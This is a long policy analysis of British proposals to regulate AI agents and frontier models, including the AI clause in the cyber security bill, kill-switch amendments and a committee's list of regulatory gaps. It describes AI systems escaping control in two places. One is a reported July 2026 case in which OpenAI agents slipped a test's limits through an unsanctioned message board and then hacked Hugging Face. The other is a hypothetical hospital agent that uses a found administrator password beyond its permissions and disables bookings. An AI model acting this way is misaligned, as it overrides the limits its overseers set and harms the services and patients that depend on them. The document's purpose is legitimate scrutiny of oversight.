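The new rules apply when a system is compromised and the cause may be a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. No one has to prove first that an agent was responsible. In the first hours after a failure, a hospital or power company often won't know whether an agent, an employee or a hacker caused it, and the evidence might be gone by the time anyone can prove it.

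The trigger probably leaves out most cyber attacks that use AI. A criminal who sends an agent to steal patient records has not lost control of it, because the agent is doing what the criminal wants. The ordinary rules on cyber incidents would still apply to that attack. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 would count as a loss of control, but the British rules would apply only if the agents had compromised a system the bill covers.

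The clause leaves its main definitions to secondary legislation, so ministers would have to decide what counts as an AI agent. This is difficult because simple software can also act without supervision. A program that sends scheduled appointment reminders does so, but few people would call it an agent. If the definition depended on how much freedom a system has, a hospital might not know whether its software qualified until something went wrong.

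Regulations under the clause could create powers to inspect organisations, require tests and impose penalties. Narayan's October statement is the best guide to what ministers want from them. He wanted organisations to identify and report near misses, and to reduce the risks that arise when many of them depend on AI. He also wanted investigators to understand AI incidents properly and share the lessons. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* similarly describes the purpose as learning how AI incidents happen and preventing repeats.

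This makes the clause look more like air accident law than like the EU's AI Act. Air accident investigators collect wreckage and recordings after a crash and publish their findings so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake. That approach suits a technology whose failures are hard to predict. But it depends on people surviving the first failure, and it would do little about a rare catastrophe.

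Ministers still have to consult industry, draft the regulations and put them to a vote in both Houses, so the clause will probably not impose duties on any organisation until well into 2027. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that many of the bill's main reforms also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

### A hospital's booking system

Suppose an NHS trust in England uses an AI agent to reschedule outpatient appointments. The agent has permission to move bookings but not to change the booking system. It finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, uses it to clear a backlog faster, and accidentally disables the system. Staff have to cancel two days of clinics.

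The trust would have to report a failure this serious even without the AI clause. As introduced, the bill gives an essential service 24 hours to notify its regulator of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The trust's regulator is the Department of Health and Social Care. The rules cover events that damage the security of a system, including its availability, whatever the cause, so they apply even though nobody attacked the hospital. If the agent had exposed patients' records, the trust might also have to tell the ICO under data protection law.

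Three days is a short time to work out why an agent ignored its limits. Baroness Harding, who ran the telecoms company TalkTalk when hackers stole its customers' data in 2015, proposed another report within a month of the fuller report. It would have covered the likely root cause and what the organisation had done about it. She also wanted AISI, as well as the ICO, to be able to ask digital services for progress reports.

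The AI clause could deal with the same problem differently. Regulations could require the trust to keep the agent's instructions, its permissions and a log of everything it did. Without these, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had broken a rule or the trust had never set one. The regulator could inspect the trust and make it test the agent before switching it back on. If the trust refused, or had deleted the logs, it could face a penalty.

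If a technician had noticed the agent using the password and cut it off before it disabled anything, the trust would probably not have had to report this under the rest of the bill, because patients would have lost nothing. Only data centres have to report some incidents that could have had a significant impact but did not, and Baroness Neville-Jones tried to remove that duty. Regulations under the AI clause could require hospitals to report such near misses too. These reports might be the most useful, because they could warn other trusts that may have left a password in the same sort of folder.

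However, a duty to report every near miss could overwhelm regulators, because agents often try things they are not allowed to do and ordinary access controls stop them. Ministers would need to set a threshold that requires a report when an agent takes over an administrator's account, but not when it asks for a file and gets an error message.

The table lists what each organisation would have to do. The last column is a guess at what the regulations might contain, since ministers have not written them.

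| Organisation | Duties under the rest of the bill | What regulations on AI agents might add |
|---|---|---|
| NHS trust | Notify the health department within 24 hours and report more fully within 72 | Preserve evidence, report near misses, accept inspections, test the agent |
| IT company running the agent for the trust | If it is a medium or large managed service provider, notify the ICO and affected customers | Much the same as for the trust |
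| Developer of the underlying model | None, unless the bill covers it for another reason | None, unless the bill covers it for another reason |

The trust may therefore depend on its contract to find out what happened inside the model. It can hand over its own logs, but the developer may be the only one who knows whether the same model has misbehaved for other customers, or whether a recent update made it more likely to take shortcuts. A developer that wanted to keep the trust's business would probably help, but a regulator with no power over the developer couldn't force it to.

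### Could it apply to frontier developers?

Smith argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world" by inspecting them, testing their platforms and making them test their models. In her view, if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, even an open one, the model's developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. The government denies in its factsheet that the clause creates a general framework for AI, and The Register, a technology news site, reports that the clause does not automatically cover companies that build models.

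Both accounts are partly right, because designation is possible but not automatic. Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* explains that before designating a supplier, a regulator must consult and assess how far disruption to the supplier would affect the country's way of life. As introduced, the bill also required the supplier to deal directly with an organisation the rules already cover and to rely on its own computer systems to provide the goods or services. An incident affecting those systems had to be capable of disrupting the customer.

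These conditions fit some frontier developers much better than others. A regulator would have a strong case for designating OpenAI if the company that balances Britain's electricity grid bought an AI service directly from it and could not run the grid safely when OpenAI's servers failed. The hospital's developer looks less likely to qualify, because its model matters to one booking system and the trust may have bought it through a software company. But the same developer might also supply its model directly to a big cloud company, which the 2018 rules already cover, so the trust's use of an intermediary would not always rule out designation.

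Smith's example of an open model is weaker. A hospital that has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers can keep using it even if the developer's systems go down. The conditions for critical suppliers were designed for a company whose failure would cut off its customers, and they barely cover a product that keeps working but behaves badly.

Two facts make Smith's warning more plausible than the factsheet suggests. Narayan, who took the bill through Commons committee, told MPs in February that even small suppliers could be "caught in scope" through designation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). Lord Ravensdale thought it necessary to propose a rule against designating a company solely because it supplied one essential service. He wanted regulators to consider how many services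 depended on the supplier, how easily those services could replace it, and whether ordinary contracts could manage the risk. His amendment would have made it harder to designate a developer because of one unusual customer.

Ministers may have other ways to cover developers under the bill. Part 3 lets them extend the rules to more sectors by regulation, so a future government might argue that frontier models had become essential to the economy. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones raised another possibility when they asked whether the definition of a digital service already included AI agents and large language models. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet does something fairly similar to a cloud company.

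A foreign developer would not be exempt, because the 2018 rules already apply to overseas cloud companies that serve British customers. Enforcement would be harder because a British inspector can't inspect an office in San Francisco, but a regulator could fine the company or press its British customers to stop using the product.

The clause is best read as creating a power over essential services that ministers could extend to a few of those services' AI suppliers, which is much narrower than a power over AI companies in general. A factsheet does not bind a later minister, so the limits of the power will depend on the wording of the Act and the regulations. As ministers have described it, the clause would not give AISI a right to examine models before release.

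On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds refused to make testing of frontier models compulsory, although his government had already asked Parliament for a power that could include compulsory tests. The two positions are compatible if ministers test only the systems that essential services use, but they would conflict if a regulator designated an American developer and demanded tests of its model.

### Why the late timing matters

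Smith also objected to how the government introduced the clause. It tabled the amendment a week before the debate, at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill on 16 June, four months before the clause existed. In November, they could consider it only as one of the changes the Lords sent back.

Specialist committees had little chance to scrutinise the clause. One Lords committee checks whether bills give ministers too much power to make law, and it looks for clauses like this one, which leaves its definitions, duties and penalties to ministers. But UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the committee's report on 21 July, three months before the clause appeared.

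Ministers can reply that Parliament will vote again on the regulations after a consultation. That vote is a safeguard, but a weak one, because the Commons has not rejected any regulations since 1979. Members would also have to accept or reject the regulations as a whole, even if they liked the duty to preserve evidence but thought the definition of an agent far too wide.

They can also say, correctly, that peers had been demanding action on AI for months, and leaving AI out would have meant waiting for another bill. But Spencer had raised AI failures and near misses in an amendment in February, when Narayan was the minister answering for the bill. If the government had started drafting then, the Commons could have examined its clause line by line.

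Other peers thought the whole bill did too little. Martin (2026), in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the National Resilience Committee urged ministers on 16 November to widen the rules and give regulators enough resources to enforce them. The recommendation on resources applies to AI agents in particular. A health regulator may know hospitals well but have nobody who can read an agent's logs, so it would probably need AISI's help.

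### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

The government's clause is mostly about learning from incidents, but some members of both Houses had wanted a power to stop them. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed what supporters called an AI "kill switch". According to Computer Weekly, it would have let the government shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it.

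UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would also have required reports on AI emergencies to consider attacks by hostile states and others, cyber attacks by autonomous systems, and the development of AI that could escape human oversight, such as "superintelligent AI". Ministers could not have limited these reports to failures that had already happened.

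Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords. In September, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems and the data centres that run them. Neither version appears to have become part of the bill.

A legal power to shut down a data centre would establish in advance who can give the order. Without one, officials might spend the first hours of an emergency arguing with a company's lawyers. In its planning for AI incidents, the government still has to decide who can give that order.

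A data centre may hold hospital records and payment systems as well as the dangerous agent, so turning everything off could do more harm than the agent would have done. The order would also have no effect on servers abroad. Kelly's article raises the related problem of how much British organisations rely on foreign technology. They experienced this in June, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone. A British kill switch would need a plan for the services that stopped working when ministers used it.

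The bill does give ministers a narrower emergency power. When national security is at risk, they can issue directions to organisations covered by the rules. These include large data centres, so ministers could perhaps order one to disconnect a customer, which would be less drastic than closing the whole data centre. But they might not be able to use this power against an agent causing trouble from a small company's server, because the rules might not cover the company and the trouble might not threaten national security.

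## Should Parliament legislate for frontier AI now?

The cyber security bill would deal with AI agents mainly after they had compromised an essential service. On 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a much broader law. In *Guardrails for growth*, they argued that the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks from AI the country accepts. Within three weeks, ministers made clear that they would rather seek an international agreement first.

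The case for acting now is much stronger for some of the committee's proposals than for others. A duty to report serious incidents would add little to frontier developers' obligations, because California and the EU already impose one. A power to block a model is harder to design, because there is no agreement on how dangerous a model must be to justify blocking it.

### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs put this evidence to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI the same afternoon. The last witnesses listed in the committee's *AI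 adoption, safety and governance* (2026) are AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants. The committee finished its report four weeks later and plans to publish more.

The ten gaps fall into four groups. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not the committee's own recommendations.

| Group | What the committee found missing | What filling the gap might involve |
|---|---|---|
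| Standards | Definitions of harm and acceptable risk; safety evidence before release | Ministers limit how much a model may help someone make a pathogen, and developers show that a new model stays within the limit |
| Access and evidence | Powers to see models; independent checks of safety claims; compulsory incident reports; enough protection for whistleblowers | A public body examines models by right, and an employee can report a hidden failure without losing her job |
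| Power to stop | Enough control over training, containment and internal use; a power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A regulator orders a developer to pause a test, or to delay publishing a model's weights |
| Redress | Adequate rules on liability and compensation | A business damaged by an AI agent recovers its losses from the developer |

An incident involving OpenAI's agents shows why the Commons science committee looked beyond pre-release tests. In July 2026 the agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, described the incident in a September letter and asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied.

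A right for AISI to examine finished models would not have prevented the escape, which happened inside the company, but containment controls might have. Under compulsory reporting, the government would have learned of the escape promptly, and liability rules would have settled whether Hugging Face could claim its costs.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the easiest gaps to fill because neither requires an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. A company knows if its AI agents have broken into someone else's computers. British law already protects workers who disclose crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. A Google DeepMind engineer in London would have a clearer claim to that protection if her employer had a legal duty to contain its models.

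The power to stop a model depends on standards that do not exist yet. If a regulator halted a release without a defined limit on risk, the company could reasonably argue in court that it had broken no rule. Parliament could grant the power first and leave the limits to secondary legislation, but ministers would then have to choose the limits with little scientific agreement to guide them.

### Five approaches and a separate regulator

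The committee thought that no single kind of law would be enough. It suggested five approaches that might have to work together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal offences for using models to do harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

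The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. It resembles the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which makes employers protect people as far as is "reasonably practicable" and leaves most of the detail to regulations and guidance. A duty like that could cover dangers nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it. But it would be harder to apply to AI developers than to employers, who can inspect a factory floor, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything millions of users will ask it to do. Courts would have to decide how much foresight to expect.

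Each of the other approaches also has limits. A new offence does not stop a criminal whom the police can't find, and a right to compensation is of little use after a catastrophe. A convention would depend on other countries. The committee therefore asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This would be useful because the rules on chatbots, deepfakes, AI agents and financial suppliers come from separate Acts and bills.

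AISI relies on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talented staff, and the committee wanted a separate regulator to protect both. A researcher who wants to study models may not want to spend months preparing a legal case.

If AISI is separate from the regulator, developers might stop being candid with it if it passes on everything it learns, but the regulator could remain unaware of a danger AISI has already found if it passes on nothing. AISI should probably keep routine findings confidential but report serious dangers, under rules that developers know in advance.

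The committee also presented its plan as good for growth. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to the country's output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. But the OECD was estimating the effect of AI, not of regulating it. Rules might increase trust and speed up adoption, but they might also delay products, and the committee's figures can't show which effect would be larger.

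The government does not appear to have published a response to the committee's report. Departments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so one is due around 18 January 2027. Ministers' public comments differ. In a letter of 23 September, before the report, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. On 30 November Byrne told Burnham that the prime minister's four principles echoed many of the committee's. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds rejected a British law altogether. Corbett reports that Reynolds did not think domestic legislation could put the brakes on the most advanced AI.

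### Rival proposals

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has been trying to legislate on AI since before the present government took office. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to make sure that existing regulators take account of AI, keep their approaches consistent and look for gaps between them. The Authority would do much of the central risk function's job, but would have a basis in statute. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint an AI officer, and anyone training a model would have to give the Authority a record of the copyrighted work and other third-party data used.

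The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but the general election stopped it before MPs could debate it. Lord Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026. The bill would do more to help people harmed by ordinary uses of AI than to control frontier models, because it gives nobody a right to test a model before release. It also covers so many businesses that a hairdresser with an AI booking system might need an AI officer unless ministers exempted small firms.

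The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, also proposes a broad law. The committee was worried about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and scans faces in public without consent. It concluded that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm.

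The human rights committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Its chair, Alex Sobel, who also proposed the AI "kill switch", wants a single AI regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). Under these proposals, the rejected applicant in the biased loan case could complain to one body, and the developer would share responsibility with the bank. But a new regulator would have to learn what the FCA already knows about lending, or spend its time negotiating with the FCA over who should act.

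Campaigners took up the human rights committee's proposals. A group including Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE wrote to Burnham on 17 November to complain that the government had missed its deadline for responding. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) reproduces their letter, which asked for:

- compulsory duties at every stage of building and using AI;
- bans on AI that is incompatible with human rights;
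- an independent regulator with enough power and money;
- ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights;
- no exemptions that weaken people's rights.

The government responded three days later by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Other campaigners care most about superintelligence. By the end of 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had backed a call by ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Breese reports that there are proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States for laws specifically on superintelligence, but no country has passed one. According to Constantin, on 6 December 2026 Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause. Britain could not bring about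 a pause alone, because developers do most of their training in the United States and China.

Others mainly want the government to decide something. Lavanya Rangarajan of Policy Connect, a think tank, wrote after the King's Speech in May that the harm from delay was most visible in copyright, where authors and developers still did not know what the law would be. She argued that sandboxes and growth zones were no substitute for a coherent framework.

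### Does existing law already do the job?

Reynolds's main alternative to a new law is Britain's existing reliance on sector regulators, which EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports he defended. The Commons science committee also thought in May 2024 that regulation by sector was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The committee added that the next government should be ready to legislate if this approach proved insufficient.

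Reynolds has a good argument about most uses of AI. The FCA, the ICO and the courts can all act on a biased lending decision, and they need staff and evidence more than another Act. A shared team of technical experts might help them sooner than a new regulator, but none of this helps with a model that escapes during a test.

Narayan's September claim that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain is less convincing. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. He told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to obtain rights over very large datasets. British law also allows some copying for non-commercial research by people who have lawful access to the works.

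Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing said that Getty Images' case against Stability AI was the closest British courts had come to testing the point. However, Getty dropped its claim about training before the trial ended.

Getty also dropped its copyright claim about the pictures that users generated, after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts. In November 2025 the High Court rejected the rest of the copyright case and found only limited trade mark infringement, in pictures where older versions of the model had reproduced Getty's watermarks. The judge did not decide whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed work would be unlawful, so Narayan was relying on a ruling the court had not made.

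Even a clear ruling for copyright owners would do little for safety. Copyright law restricts copying without permission, so a company that paid every author in the country for permission could still train a model capable of attacking a hospital.

### Would the law go out of date?

Frontier models improve within months, while an Act often takes a year or more to prepare and pass. Labour's short bill of 2024 shows how quickly a law could become outdated. It apparently did not cover incident reports or developers' internal use of models, and two years later, the committee included both among the ten gaps it identified.

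But an incomplete law might still have been useful. Its testing duty might have helped AISI in September 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, Parliament could have added a duty to report incidents, which would have been easier than writing a new law.

A law will also last longer if it avoids technical detail. The Health and Safety at Work Act has lasted more than 50 years partly because it does not list every machine. California's law includes a computing threshold, but it requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The committee also thought regulation would have to become more flexible.

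Flexibility has drawbacks, as the AI agent clause shows. Leaving detail out of an Act gives ministers more discretion, and a company may not know what a broad duty requires until a regulator publishes guidance. A reasonable compromise would be to put the duties and the limits on ministers' powers in the Act, and leave thresholds and reporting forms to secondary legislation.

### Would big companies benefit?

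Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could protect them from competition, because the same compliance cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A cost of £2 million would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in £10 billion, but 10% for one that brings in £20 million.

In February 2024, a Lords committee warned that the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves, was "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). In its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024), the committee said that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that favoured them. It wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

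Parliament can reduce the burden on small companies by exempting them, as California does with its revenue threshold. This works less well for open models, because a small company or a university can publish a powerful model that others copy thousands of times. A revenue threshold could therefore exempt some of the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Leaving the system voluntary does not prevent capture either. Developers have hired people who know the British government well. Anthropic's policy head for Europe, Lord Booth-Smith, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff, and George Osborne, the former chancellor, runs OpenAI's work with governments. In her September letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep chairing a public research agency.

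Although none of these appointments proves that a company has influenced a particular decision, they show why published duties have an advantage over private agreements. If Anthropic persuaded ministers to weaken a reporting rule, MPs could at least see the new wording, but few people would know if it persuaded AISI to accept less access.

### Catastrophe and present harm

The Lords committee also complained in 2024 that ministers were focusing too much on a narrow view of AI safety. Many campaigners still worry that fear of a future disaster will distract from the people AI is harming now. Breese contrasts warnings of human extinction with harms that have already happened, such as a false intelligence report produced with AI that could have led to war. The human rights committee gives more ordinary examples, but these may affect far more people in Britain.

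Frontier AI competes with other AI harms for attention because Parliament has time for only so many bills. AISI stopped working on bias when ministers renamed it in 2025. A law limited to frontier developers would not help a prisoner whom a simple prediction tool had labelled dangerous.

Some duties would help with both kinds of harm. Requiring developers to share what they know about a model's faults could help a bank find out why its loans were biased and help AISI look for dangerous abilities. Liability rules could also cover both. Other measures have little in common, and the attempt to combine copyright with safety testing in 2025 produced no bill. Parliament would probably do better with a short frontier AI bill and a separate one on rights, as long as ministers did not use the first as an excuse to drop the second.

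People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *AI safety*, a Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disputes over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, which Byrne quotes, AISI said that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain".

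Uncertainty is a better argument against bans than against disclosure. Someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can reasonably object to stopping a useful model. But sceptics and pessimists should both want to know how often agents escape, because the answer would help show who is right. Some evidence of danger also now comes from real attacks. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Narayan had said in October that a major attack on Britain like the Medicare breach was "likely, if not inevitable".

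Worries about growth have also held ministers back. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer said that the UK feared impeding growth and pointed to damage from regulation in Europe. The peer argued that regulation and growth were compatible, and asked why the government would legislate on cyber security across the economy but hesitate over AI safety.

### Waiting for the G20

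Burnham wants G20 members to agree the Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. When MPs asked on 30 November whether he would introduce an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter. He also admitted that the cyber security bill did not fully deal with the wider challenges. AISI is due to publish technical proposals before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain will take over the presidency.

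Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an international agreement that both countries accepted would reach far more of them than a British Act. It would also address Reynolds's fear of losing access to models, since no company could escape the rules by avoiding Britain.

But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what its leaders sign. Its members include China, Russia and the United States, and the United States refused to sign even the non-binding declaration in Paris. The compact is therefore likely to be vague or late. Even if it succeeded, each country would still have to decide how to make its companies comply.

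Alongside its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Such a convention would be a treaty, binding the countries that ratify it. But in Britain a treaty does not normally give regulators new powers or companies new duties until Parliament passes a law, so even if a convention were agreed, ministers would have to return to the bill they have been postponing.

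Britain's record on its last AI treaty is not encouraging. It signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, and campaigners were still asking it to ratify the convention in November 2026. If ministers wait for the G20 summit and introduce a bill straight afterwards, developers will probably not have new duties before late 2028.

The Dumfries House Principles require even less of developers. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and confidential talks followed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the principles on 4 December, the day of a Buckingham Palace reception whose guests included participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred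 AI* (2026) reports ten principles, which call for AI to serve people and the environment, for "prudence at the frontier" and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

The foundation, which organises private discussions on international affairs, says that the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they would keep humans responsible for the most consequential decisions. This is a sound idea, but a company could endorse it without changing anything it does. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that engineers now had to put them into practice. He said this meant making clear who is accountable at each stage and being ready to step in when something goes wrong, which are close to the duties that a law would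 contain.

Britain could pass a law and still pursue an international agreement. A short Act on incident reports and published safety frameworks would leave most of the G20's questions open, and would give British negotiators some experience to offer. California passed its law without waiting for the rest of the world. Britain would have less power to enforce a similar law, because several of the biggest developers are based in California, but it could ask for much the same documents.

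### What the public wants

Surveys show broad support for regulation, but what people support depends a lot on the question. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. Of these, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product if it posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Separately, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey about two years earlier.

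These answers support regulation in general more than they support a frontier AI bill. The question about comfort was about laws that ban some uses of AI and guide the rest, a description that fits the human rights committee's approach at least as well as Byrne's. A sector regulator might also be able to stop the use of a product without any new power over the company that trained the model.

YouGov asked about the most advanced AI more directly in a poll for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. Of 2,344 British adults, 87% backed a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI paid for the poll, so the choice of questions deserves some suspicion. People can easily agree that a company should prove its product safe, but AISI's staff had said only months earlier that testers could not yet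 certify any AI system as safe.

Both surveys are nearly two years old and came before the escaped agents, the Medicare breach and the interruption to AISI's access, so opinion may have changed. Neither headline question covered whether people would still want a law if Britain might lose access to the best models as a result, a risk that is now the government's main objection.
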